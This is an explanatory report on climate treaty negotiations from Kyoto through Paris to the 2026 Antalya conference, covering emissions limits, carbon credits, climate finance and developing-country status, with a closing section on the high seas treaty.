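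The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* reported that members of the US Congress feared such an agreement would put American companies at a disadvantage in world markets. Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, proposed a resolution on the coming treaty. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 on 25 July 1997, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

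The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) stated that the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that set new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce" emissions "within the same compliance period". The senators named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea, and expected developing countries' emissions to pass those of the OECD as early as 2015.

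A ceiling on the growth of China's emissions might have met the Senate's condition, which did not require equal cuts. A delay like the one in the ozone treaty would not have met it, because developing countries' limits would have started only after the first period had ended. The Berlin Mandate ruled out any new limit on developing countries, so no treaty could satisfy both the Senate and the mandate.

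The resolution was not binding, but ratification needed the votes of 67 of the 100 senators. The Clinton administration signed the treaty in November 1998 and never submitted it to the Senate. In interviews years later, people close to the talks offered two main explanations for why the negotiators went ahead. Some said delegations had thought the Senate was bluffing. The more widely supported explanation was that the administration had already given up on ratification and wanted an agreement that made it look good on climate.

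### Kyoto's limits and the rule for starting them

The parties adopted the protocol in Kyoto on 11 December 1997. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* lists limits for 38 states and the European Community, covering six greenhouse gases over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Together the limits were meant to bring these countries' emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels. Each country received an allowance for the whole period:

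allowance = percentage limit × 1990 emissions × 5

A country that emitted 600 million tonnes in 1990 and had a limit of 94% could emit 600 × 0.94 × 5 = 2,820 million tonnes over five years. If it emitted more, it had to buy unused allowances from other countries or credits from projects abroad.

| Country | Limit, as % of 1990 emissions | Share of Annex I carbon dioxide in 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93 | 36.1% |
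| Russia | 100 | 17.4% |
| Japan | 94 | 8.5% |
| Germany | 92 | 7.4% |
| Britain | 92 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 94 | 3.3% |
| Australia | 108 | 2.1% |

The rich countries also set different limits for themselves, largely by bargaining. Iceland could raise its emissions by 10%. The EU's members then pooled their limits and divided them again, so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21% while Portugal could raise its by 27%. Russia's limit was the loosest in practice, because its emissions had already fallen by about a third with the collapse of Soviet industry, and it would have a large surplus of allowances to sell without making any further cuts.

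Kyoto could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including Annex I countries that accounted for at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The rule protected early members from being bound while their competitors were not. It also gave other large emitters a great deal of leverage once President Bush rejected the treaty in March 2001.

Without the United States, the other Annex I countries had 63.9% of the emissions, only 8.9 points above the 55% the treaty needed to take effect. If Russia had also refused, the total would have fallen to 46.5%. If Japan had refused instead, the total would have been 55.4%, barely enough, but Australia refused in 2002, and without both Japan and Australia the total would have been 53.3%. Russia and Japan could therefore each demand concessions. The other parties nearly doubled the credit that Russia could claim for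 its forests, and in May 2004 the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia ratified the treaty that November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005.

McLean and Stone see the EU as the main force behind ratification. EU governments ratified together and offered other countries inducements, including EU membership. In terms of the participation condition, payments and other benefits from outside the climate treaty made up for its costs.

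### Participation rose while coverage fell

Kyoto eventually had 192 parties, including every UN member state except the United States, Canada, Andorra and South Sudan, but the share of global emissions covered by its targets fell. The figures below are approximate shares of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement.

| Countries | 1990 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries given limits at Kyoto | 65% | 42% |
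| The same countries without the United States | 42% | 25% |
| China | 11% | 26% |

The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol removed more than a third of the emissions it was meant to cover. Economic growth elsewhere removed much of the remaining coverage, because emissions were rising fastest in countries without limits. China's annual emissions increased by about 6 billion tonnes between 1990 and 2010, whereas a 5% cut in the 13.7 billion tonnes that Annex I countries reported for 1990 would have been about 0.7 billion tonnes.

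Canada's case shows how weakly the treaty bound even a country that had ratified it. By 2008 Canada's emissions were about 24% above the 1990 level, while its limit was 6% below. If the country in the earlier example emitted 700 million tonnes a year, it would exceed its allowance by 680 million tonnes over the five years, and buying credits at 20 dollars each would cost 13.6 billion dollars. Canada's government estimated its own cost at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The penalty for missing a limit was to subtract 1.3 times the excess from the country's allowance in the next period, which had no effect on a country that did not accept another limit. Any party could leave with a year's notice. Canada gave notice in December 2011 and was out by 15 December 2012, two weeks before the period ended.

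Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with their limits for its first period, nine of them only by using allowances or credits from abroad. But much of the group's reduction came from the collapse of industry in Eastern Europe before the protocol existed.

### Why countries ratified

Joining Kyoto required almost nothing of most developing countries, since they had no emissions limits to meet. It is harder to tell whether they waited for others or followed them. Sauquet (2011), in *Exploring the Nature of Strategic Interactions in the Ratification Process*, studied how long 164 countries took to ratify Kyoto between 1998 and 2009. By 2009, 84% had ratified, and the median country took five years. The busiest year was 2002, with 54 ratifications, soon after governments had agreed on the rules for projects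 in developing countries.

Sauquet estimated each country's chance of ratifying in a given year, allowing for income, democracy, education and oil exports. A country became less likely to ratify as the total number of ratifiers rose, which fits free-riding. It became more likely to ratify when countries that bought its exports, or that later funded climate projects on its territory, had ratified. Decisions by neighbours had no clear effect. As a check, Sauquet also paired countries by alphabetical position, and those pairings had no effect.

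The result about project funders is less convincing than the one about trade. Only countries that had ratified could host projects, so countries that stayed out had no funders in the data, and ratification may have brought the funders instead of the reverse. Sauquet also reported that more democratic countries were more likely to ratify and fuel exporters were less likely to. An earlier study by Jana von Stein (2008) also found that democracy and lobby groups influenced ratification.

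### Whether the limits reduced world emissions

In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2011), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared countries' domestic emissions with their carbon footprints. A country's carbon footprint is its domestic emissions plus the emissions from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. For example, a country that emits 100 tonnes at home, and whose imports account for 10 tonnes more than its exports, has a footprint of 110 tonnes. If it cuts domestic emissions to 93 tonnes but the gap between imports and exports grows to 17 tonnes, its footprint is still 110.

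The data covered 40 countries with more than 80% of the world's emissions, from 1995 to 2007. Comparing countries that ratified Kyoto with those that did not could mislead, because countries whose emissions were going to fall anyway may have been more willing to accept limits. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto limits. Governments that favour one treaty tend to favour the other, but joining the court should not affect a country's emissions.

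Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto limits cut domestic emissions by about 7%, left carbon footprints unchanged and raised the ratio of imported to domestic emissions by about 14 percentage points. They concluded that the treaty had "at best no effect" on world emissions. In a companion study of trade between pairs of countries, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2011), they found that countries with limits increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without limits by about 8%.

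This is the strongest evidence that the exemption let emissions move, but it has weaknesses. The data end before the limits began to apply in 2008, so they capture how firms and governments reacted to ratification. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most countries ratified Kyoto, and a surge in its exports could look like leakage if rich countries with limits bought more of them than other countries did. The estimates also change considerably depending on how the analysis treats Eastern European countries. Finally, membership in the court is an imperfect instrument because the members include the whole EU, which adopted other climate and energy policies in the same years.

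### How the two lists hardened into two blocs

Placing a country on one list gave it a reason to defend the division between the lists. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2012), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, proposed that the lists created disputes beyond those arising from real differences between countries. Delegates who negotiate with the same group for years may come to share its positions, and members also gain by defending the group's privileges. The three researchers tested this idea on nine prominent participants over two years of talks and found that list membership helped to explain their positions even after accounting for national circumstances.

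Nine countries is a small sample, and countries on the same list are alike in many ways besides being on it. In a larger, later study, *Institutionalization of a cleavage*, Castro and Kammerer (2021) used summaries of negotiations from 1995 to 2013 to record when pairs of countries agreed or disagreed. They concluded that the divide had more to do with material incentives than with group identity. If so, rich countries outside Annex I defended the list mainly because leaving the exempt group would be expensive, and a treaty could loosen the blocs by changing that cost.

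Kyoto's list of limits was hard to change. Three quarters of the parties had to accept any amendment to it, and the country concerned had to consent in writing, so a country could keep its exemption by not responding.

### Payment through carbon credits

Before Kyoto, Brazil proposed fining rich countries that exceeded their limits and spending the money on clean development in poorer ones. Negotiators turned this into the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let rich countries pay for emission cuts in developing countries and count them as their own. A developer would propose a project, such as a wind farm in India, and estimate how much carbon dioxide the country would have emitted without it. Auditors checked the figures, and a board set up by the parties issued one credit for each tonne avoided. A company or government with a Kyoto limit could then buy the credit and emit one tonne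 more at home. Two percent of the credits went to a fund for adapting to climate change.

The CDM was the main direct reward for developing countries that joined Kyoto. Its credits let rich countries make their promised cuts in cheaper places, but did not add to those cuts. The credits represented real cuts only if the projects would not have happened without them, a condition called additionality. If a rich country uses 100 one-tonne credits and only 40 represent real cuts, world emissions are 60 tonnes higher than if it had made the cuts at home.

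Kyoto's rules treated one tonne of HFC-23, the waste gas from making the coolant HCFC-22, as equal to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and burning it was cheap. A factory making 10,000 tonnes of coolant a year could earn carbon credits for burning waste gas equal to at most 3% of that, or 300 tonnes. This would earn it about 3.5 million credits, worth 35 million euros at 10 euros each. If the factory improved its process and halved its waste, it would also halve this income.

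Michael Wara calculated in *Nature* in 2007 that buyers would pay about 4.7 billion euros up to 2012 for credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a coolant, while destroying the gas would cost less than 100 million. Factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from selling the coolant. Lambert Schneider reported in 2011 that some plants had produced more waste gas or more coolant when they could claim credits than when they could not. The credits also subsidised the coolant, which the ozone treaty's parties had agreed to phase out.

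Governments saw part of the problem early. A 2005 UNFCCC decision dealt with requests for credits from new HCFC-22 plants, and the parties never let such plants into the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). But nineteen older plants, mostly in China and India, received nearly half of all credits issued in the early years. The CDM's board tightened the rules in 2011, and the EU, the largest buyer, stopped accepting credits from these plants in 2013.

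Martin Cames and colleagues reviewed the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) for the European Commission in 2016. They judged that 85% of the projects they covered were unlikely to have produced additional emission cuts of the size claimed, and that only 2% were very likely to have done so. They assessed projects by type, based on costs, credit prices and rules.

Raphael Calel, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues used a more direct test in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, a study of 1,350 Indian wind farms. They looked for subsidised farms that should have been at least as profitable as farms built without credits, because investors would very likely have built those without credits too. By that measure, at least 52% of the credits went to projects that did not need them.

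*What determines UN approval of greenhouse gas emission reduction projects* (Flues, Michaelowa and Michaelowa, 2009) found signs that the political interests of particular countries and groups, as well as the formal criteria, influenced the CDM board's supposedly technical decisions.

Defenders of the CDM reply that critics judge it against an ideal. It registered more than 7,800 projects in about a hundred countries, trained officials and auditors to measure emissions, and brought technology to places that had received little. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found in 2008 that 43% of 644 early projects involved a transfer of technology from abroad, and that these accounted for 84% of the expected emission cuts. The HFC-23 plants burned the gas, and measured world emissions of it fell between 2006 and 2009, then rose again as production grew in factories without credits. Defenders see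 this as evidence that the payments worked, even if they were too high.

The reply is fair about HFC-23, since nobody seriously argues that most factories would have burned the gas without payment. It is weaker for wind farms and dams. Those projects could bring useful training and technology even if their credits did not represent real emissions cuts, but buyers had used the credits to emit more. The benefits were also uneven, with China receiving more than half of all credits and Africa hosting about 3% of projects. The scheme rewarded developing countries for joining Kyoto, but they could no longer sell CDM credits if they accepted emissions limits of their own, which gave them another reason never to take on the heavier duties.

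### The failure at Copenhagen

Kyoto's limits ran only to 2012, and its parties had to start discussing the next ones by 2005. In Bali in 2007, countries set the December 2009 Copenhagen conference as the deadline for a new agreement. Kyoto's parties negotiated further limits for rich countries in one group, while all the convention's parties, including the United States, negotiated everything else in another.

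Rich and developing countries were still almost as far apart as they had been in 1997. Developing countries wanted rich countries to accept a second round of Kyoto limits. Japan, Russia and Canada did not want new limits while the United States and China, which together produced about 42% of the world's carbon dioxide, had none. President Obama wanted an agreement but still needed the Senate's approval. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that the United States should stay out of any deal that exempted developing countries, as it had stayed out of Kyoto.

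More than a hundred heads of state and government attended the 2009 Copenhagen conference. Rietig, in *International Climate Change Politics*, describes strong public pressure for a binding treaty and a result widely considered a major disappointment. A small group of leading and emerging economies drafted the Copenhagen Accord, and Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Several governments outside the group, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected that a few countries had written it. Adoption required consensus, so the full conference only "took note" of the text.

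The accord set no binding limits. Each government would choose its own emissions target and submit it by the end of January 2010. Rich countries promised 30 billion dollars for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of 100 billion a year by 2020. According to *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance*, the EU gave up its defence of Kyoto's model to bring the United States back in. The EU, Australia and a few others still accepted a second round of Kyoto limits in 2012, covering roughly 15% of world emissions. Too few parties ratified it in time, so it took legal effect only on 31 December 2020, the day it expired.

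## The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own duty, 2009 to 2026

The Copenhagen Accord had no legal standing, but governments soon adopted its method. At Cancún in December 2010, the parties to the climate convention accepted most of its contents, including the goal of 100 billion dollars a year for developing countries, and created the Green Climate Fund to handle part of the money. They also recorded the emissions pledges that governments had sent in since Copenhagen, with developed countries' pledges in one document and developing countries' in another, which kept the old division between the two groups.

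In Durban a year later, the parties agreed to negotiate a new deal by 2015 that would be "applicable to all Parties". The decision left out CBDR because the United States feared that any mention of it would bring back Kyoto's division. China and India replied that the deal would be "under the Convention", so the convention's principles would still apply. In 2013 the parties asked every country to prepare an "intended nationally determined contribution". They chose "contribution" because many developing countries would not accept "commitment".

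The United States and China settled the wording on differentiation in November 2014. President Obama announced that the United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025, and President Xi announced that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Their joint statement added "in light of different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and all the parties accepted the addition in Lima a month later. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017) reports a common reading that the two countries meant to spur less willing governments to act.

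By 1 October 2015, two months before the Paris conference, 147 parties had submitted pledges. Together they produced about 86% of the world's emissions in 2010, compared with roughly 15% for the countries that had accepted a second round of Kyoto limits. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it took effect less than eleven months later.

### Where duties still differ

The Paris Agreement has no annexes. Its articles refer to "developed" and "developing" countries but do not define them. Under Article 4.2, every party must prepare a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a climate plan it writes itself, and submit a new one every five years. It must also take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the plan, but it has no legal duty to meet the plan's target.

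| Article | General rule | How countries differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Parties will apply the agreement in line with equity and CBDR | According to "different national circumstances" |
| 4.3 | Each new NDC will go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition" | Each party judges what its own responsibilities and capabilities allow |
| 4.4 | Every country should cut or limit its emissions | Developed countries should set absolute cuts for the whole economy; the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards such targets |
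| 9 | Developed countries must help to finance developing countries' climate action | Other countries may contribute voluntarily |
| 13 | Every party must report its emissions and its progress | Developing countries that need flexibility can have it |
| 15 | A committee of experts helps parties comply and cannot punish them | The committee considers each party's capabilities |

Article 4.4 almost stopped the deal. The last draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead by setting absolute targets, while developing countries "should" increase their efforts. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty and "should" a recommendation. Obama planned to join without a Senate vote, and his lawyers thought a binding emissions target would require one. The American delegation said it could not accept the text. The organisers called "shall" a drafting mistake, and an official read out the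 change to "should" in a list of small corrections just before the conference adopted the agreement.

Coverage is therefore zero in the strict sense. Nearly all of the world's emissions came under a duty to plan and report instead.

Differentiation is most detailed in the reporting rules, which the parties agreed in Katowice in 2018. Reports must normally include emissions data no more than two years old, but a developing country that needs flexibility may use data three years old. The country decides for itself whether it needs this flexibility. It must explain why and estimate when it will improve, and the experts who review its report may not challenge its decision. The Article 15 committee can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to submit an NDC or a required report, but not because a target is weak or the party missed it.

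Carlarne (2019), in *Balancing Equity and Effectiveness*, considers the agreement a more effective model for cooperation despite its lack of a precise roadmap. The agreement seems to have weakened the divide between the two blocs. In September 2025, China announced its first absolute economy-wide target, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Letting countries set their own targets also produced pledges that are hard to compare. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) found plans ranging from absolute economy-wide cuts to general strategies for low-emission development.

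### Pledges that depend on foreign support

Many developing countries made two promises in their NDCs, one they would keep on their own and a larger one they would keep only with foreign support. Indonesia promised to bring its 2030 emissions to 29% below the level they would otherwise reach, and up to 41% below with support (Pickering, Pauw and colleagues, 2019, *Conditions (and risks) attached*). If Indonesia expected to emit 1,000 tonnes without any policy, it would emit 710 tonnes on its own and as little as 590 with support, so the support would add at most 120 tonnes of cuts.

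Pauw, Castro and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement*, examined all 168 NDCs that governments had submitted by then. Of these, 136 were at least partly conditional on support. Governments most often asked for training and stronger institutions (113 NDCs), followed by money to cut emissions (110), technology (109) and money to adapt to climate change (79).

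Pauw and colleagues then estimated what the conditional plans would cost. Only some governments gave figures, so the team applied the average of those figures to the rest.

| Type of plan | Number of plans | Average cost (billion dollars) | Total (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts, partly conditional | 93 | 29.5 | 2,746 |
| Emission cuts, fully conditional | 17 | 2.8 | 47 |
| Adaptation, partly conditional | 67 | 19.3 | 1,294 |
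| Adaptation, fully conditional | 11 | 1.1 | 12 |

The plans would cost about 4.1 trillion dollars in total. If rich countries delivered 100 billion dollars a year from 2021 to 2030 and spent all of it on these plans, the resulting 1 trillion would pay for every fully conditional plan and 23% of the cost of the partly conditional ones. However, governments would pay part of the cost themselves, and in the 28 plans that gave a share, they expected foreign funding to cover 81% on average. At that share, foreign funders would pay about 3.3 trillion dollars.

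These totals are very rough, as Pauw and colleagues warn. India's estimate of 834 billion dollars is more than half of all the costs governments gave for partly conditional emission cuts. Without India, the average per plan would be about 13.7 billion dollars instead of 29.5 billion. Applying the lower average to the 41 plans without estimates would reduce the total by about 650 billion, but the available money would still fall far short of it.

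Conditions are often vague as well. Egypt's plan did not separate what it would do alone from what it would do with help, and Kiribati's plan contradicted itself on this point. Iran made its plan conditional on the end of international sanctions. This vagueness weakens donors' incentive to give, because they can't fund a specific cut if the recipient hasn't said what it is. The ozone fund avoided this problem by approving projects individually and agreeing on the extra cost of each.

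Conditional pledges remained common in later rounds. The German research institute SWP (2024) reported that 79% of the emission measures in Kenya's plan were conditional, at a cost of 14 billion dollars. It also found that countries' second round of plans added only small cuts.

### Why pledge-and-review attracts more members

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own targets and discuss them every five years, a method called pledge-and-review. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) models why this method draws in more countries than Kyoto's did. In the model, each member of a treaty promises to cut x units more than it would cut on its own. With units chosen to keep the numbers simple, a country gains 1 from every unit that another country cuts, and its own promise costs it x²/2.

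Harstad assumes that in a Kyoto-style negotiation, countries trade concessions until each promise reflects every member's interests equally. Under pledge-and-review, a country gives the others' interests a smaller weight, w, which lies between 0 and 1. One more unit of cuts then brings a weighted benefit of w to each of the other n − 1 members and costs the country x, so it promises

x = w(n − 1).

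With four members and w = 1, each promises 3 and ends up with 3 × 3 − 4.5 = 4.5. If one leaves, the other three promise only 2 each, because they have one member fewer to consider, but the leaver gets 6 for nothing. It therefore leaves. With three members each gets 2, and a leaver would also get 2, so nobody gains by going. In general a treaty holds together as long as

n ≤ 1 + 2/w.

A Kyoto-style treaty with w = 1 keeps at most three members. Lowering w to 0.1 raises the limit to 21, because each member promises less for the others' sake and so has less to gain by leaving. Harstad calculated that w = 1/97 would produce a treaty with 195 members.

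Kyoto had 37 countries with limits, far more than three. Harstad explains this by supposing that some countries, such as the EU's members, are committed to taking part whatever the method. His formulas then give these results:

| Method | Members | Promise by each | Total cuts | Net gain of each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto-style, no committed countries | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Kyoto-style, 28 committed | 28 | 27 | 756 | 364.5 |
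| Kyoto-style, 37 committed | 37 | 36 | 1,332 | 648 |
| Pledge-and-review | 195 | 2 | 390 | 386 |

In the model, a group of 37 committed countries prefers Kyoto's method, but a group of 28 or fewer prefers pledge-and-review, because other countries then carry part of the cost. This suggests that the remaining countries became readier to switch when Japan, Russia and Canada refused a second round of Kyoto limits.

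In this example, the switch reduces total cuts from 756 units, made by 28 committed countries, to 390 units, made by the 195 members of the looser treaty. The other 167 countries prefer Kyoto's method because they benefit from the 756 units of cuts without making any themselves. Harstad uses the same reasoning to explain why developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto, and he finds that the committed countries tend to switch earlier than is best for the world as a whole.

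The model fits the history, but this fit does not test the model, because Harstad chose the weight of 1/97 to match the number of parties. He also assumed that countries benefit equally from cuts and pay no one to join. His figures imply that membership is fragile. At the limit of 195 members, a country gets a payoff of 386 whether it stays or leaves, so a small change in domestic politics could make it leave.

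Laboratory evidence on pledge-and-review is discouraging. In a 2016 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg had groups of players set targets, make pledges and then contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Letting players review one another's pledges raised the targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. In a 2018 summary of the model, Harstad suggests combining stricter bargaining with trade links to give countries a reason to stay when promises become more demanding.

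### What voters in rich countries accept

Finance for poorer countries depends partly on voters in richer ones. For *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), Bechtel and Scheve surveyed 8,500 adults in the summer of 2012 (2,000 each in France, Germany and Britain, and 2,500 in the United States). Each person chose between two imaginary climate treaties, four times. A computer set the treaties' cost, membership, penalties and other features at random, so differences in how often people chose treaties with a given feature show that feature's effect.

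| Feature | Change | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the respondent's country | 1% of national income instead of 0.5% | −10 points |
| Who pays | All countries, by current emissions, instead of only rich ones | +5 to 7 points |
| Number of members | 80 instead of 20 | +9 points |
| Number of members | 160 instead of 20 | +15 points |
| Penalty for missing a target | High instead of none | −5 points |

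Having only rich countries pay, a rule close to Kyoto's, was the least popular way to share costs. People liked a treaty in which rich countries pay more than poor ones about as much as one that divides costs by emissions. They therefore objected much more to exempting poor countries entirely than to differentiation itself. They also cared more about wide membership than about keeping the cost at 0.5% of national income instead of 1%.

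Both effectiveness and fairness seem to affect support. Increasing membership from 20 to 160 raised support by 20 points among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation and by 9 points among the others. Bechtel and Scheve also asked respondents how much of a gift card they would share with a stranger, depending on what the stranger gave them. Support among those who matched the stranger's generosity was almost twice as sensitive to the number of members.

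*Obtaining public support for North-South climate funding* (Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi, 2014) used the same kind of experiment in the United States and Germany to study payments directly. Support rose when the recipient had an efficient government, when donors and recipients decided together how to spend the money, when the money paid for both emission cuts and adaptation, and when other donors contributed a large share. The recipient's income, its emissions and the damage it suffered from climate change had no significant effect. Gampfer and colleagues concluded that funds meant only as compensation would struggle to win public support. A 2025 Swiss experiment, *International climate adaptation assistance*, found that respondents preferred to help countries that trade and vote with Switzerland.

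These results favour the ozone fund's design, with its shared committee and payments tied to cuts, over a fund that pays a debt for past emissions. But a voter who prefers one imaginary treaty to another might still reject both. It is also unclear how much support depends on what other countries do. In 2019, Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer reported that telling people in the United States and China about other countries' failures did little to reduce their support for the Paris Agreement.

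### Climate finance promised and delivered

Rich countries missed the 2020 deadline for their goal of 100 billion dollars a year in climate finance. The OECD, which keeps the official count, put the total at 83.3 billion dollars in 2020 and 115.9 billion in 2022, the first year above the goal.

The parties never agreed on a definition of climate finance, so even these totals are open to dispute. Most of the public money is loans, which the OECD counts at face value. A loan of 100 million dollars at close to market interest therefore counts as much as a grant of 100 million, although the borrower must repay it. The charity Oxfam estimated that the 2022 total was worth 28 to 35 billion dollars to developing countries.

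In Baku in November 2024, the parties set a new climate finance goal of at least 300 billion dollars a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". The total includes lending by development banks and private investment that public money attracts. Developing countries had asked for 1.3 trillion a year, but that figure became a looser goal for all sources of finance. India's delegate called the outcome an optical illusion and objected that the chair had adopted it before she could speak. China can count its own aid towards the goal if it wishes, but it has no duty to pay.

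For comparison, Pauw and colleagues' estimate of foreign support works out to about 330 billion dollars a year from 2021 to 2030. Even if rich countries reach the new goal, they will do so five years after those plans end.

### The United States leaves twice

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He objected largely to what other countries could do and the money they expected, complaining that China could raise its emissions for another 13 years and that India had made its participation conditional on billions of dollars in foreign aid. The burden of the US target does not explain the decision very well, because the United States had written the target itself and had no legal duty to meet it.

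The withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Biden brought the United States back in February 2021, and Trump gave notice again in January 2025, soon after returning to office. The United States left for the second time on 27 January 2026. That month Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, which no country had left before. Such a withdrawal takes effect a year after the UN receives formal notice.

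The United States produces about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide. It lost little under the Paris Agreement by leaving, because the agreement has no trade ban on outsiders and no fund from which the United States could draw. Joining is also easy, so a new president could return without a Senate vote, but each reversal made American promises of money and emission cuts less reliable.

### The emissions gap in 2026

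Governments' plans still fall far short of the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP's October 2026 assessment, reprinted by the climate blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), put 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. In its most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

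| Reduction in emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for UNEP's most ambitious scenario | 18% | 45% |
| If countries fully carry out their new plans | 5–8% | 11–15% |

Only about two thirds of countries had submitted new plans. Even if developing countries received all the support they asked for, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above that scenario and 6 billion above one that keeps warming below 2°C. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that countries' commitments would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century. Current policies would lead to 2.8°C.

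UNEP reported in 2025 that expected warming under current policies had fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The agreement may deserve some of the credit, but solar and wind power also grew faster than forecasters expected, and nobody can observe how they would have grown without the agreement. UNEP does find evidence that climate policies reduce emissions.

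### The court's opinion and the Antalya conference

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, at Vanuatu's urging, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. Their opinion is not binding, but it narrows the freedom that the Paris Agreement seems to give each party over the content of its NDC. They held that a party must use its best efforts, and that all the NDCs together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. How much a state must do varies with its past emissions, its level of development and its circumstances.

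The court also interpreted the phrase that the United States and China had added to CBDR in 2014, "in the light of different national circumstances". It read these words to mean that a state's status as developed or developing depends on its current situation and can change. This gives a legal basis for graduation without a vote to change a list, but the court did not say which countries had already moved, and no body has the power to decide. On finance, the judges found that developed countries have a legal duty to help, although Article 9 sets no amount. They added that states outside the climate treaties, which would include the United States, still have duties under customary law.

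The parties' 2026 meeting in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November, two days late, without an overall agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Developing countries also complained that the meeting had not decided on a proposed target of 120 billion dollars for adaptation.

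Accounts differ on who was to blame. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) attributes the failure first to a small group of countries that blocked language on fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) wrote *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. They blame the EU for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

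Developing countries also objected to the EU's carbon border charge, which makes importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from producing them. The charge protects European firms from competitors that pay less for their emissions, and so reduces leakage. But it applies a European carbon price to exporters in countries that the Paris Agreement allows to set their own pace.

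The conference still agreed on 36 items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of them moves the Adaptation Fund from the Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, with developing countries keeping a majority on its board. The parties could not agree on guidance for what an NDC should contain, and put it on their next meeting's agenda. Pickering and colleagues had hoped in 2019 that this guidance would settle which parts of a plan a country could make conditional on support.

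## Benefit sharing and developing-country status in ocean, health and trade rules, 2018 to 2026

While climate negotiators let each country set its own target, negotiators on the oceans and on pandemics went back to exchanging agreed duties for promised benefits. Meanwhile, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) argued over which countries should still count as developing.

### The high seas treaty

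Companies use genes from sponges, bacteria and other sea life in medicines, cosmetics and industrial enzymes. In 2018 Robert Blasiak and colleagues counted about 13,000 genetic sequences from marine species in international patents. The German company BASF had registered 47% of them. Companies and institutes in ten countries held 98%, and 165 countries had none. Many of the organisms live in coastal waters, but the count shows how few countries were able to profit from marine genes.

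UN negotiations on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, began in September 2018. Developing countries wanted the genes of organisms found there to be the common heritage of humankind, the status that the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave to seabed minerals. Richer countries wanted any state to remain free to collect and use what it found. The treaty adopted in June 2023, known as the BBNJ (biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction) Agreement, lists both principles without ranking them.

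Much of the benefit shared under the treaty is information. A research team must tell a public clearing house about a collecting trip six months ahead, or as early as possible, and later report where it keeps the samples and data. The team must put both in publicly accessible collections within three years of starting to use them. The treaty also promises training and marine technology to developing countries.

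The money comes from the governments of developed parties, each of which must pay into a special fund every year half as much as it contributes to the treaty's budget. If the budget is 10 million dollars, a developed country with an 8% share pays 800,000 dollars to the budget and 400,000 to the fund. Even if developed parties covered the entire budget, the fund would receive only 5 million dollars a year under this rule.

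The parties can later replace these payments with a system closer to profit-sharing, such as a percentage of sales or a fee that rises with a country's overall use of marine genes. The change requires a three-quarters majority if consensus fails, and any party can delay the new system for itself by up to four years. The present rule raises little money, but a company cannot avoid it by moving its laboratory, because the payment does not depend on where companies work. A charge on sales would raise more but give companies a reason to move to countries outside the treaty.

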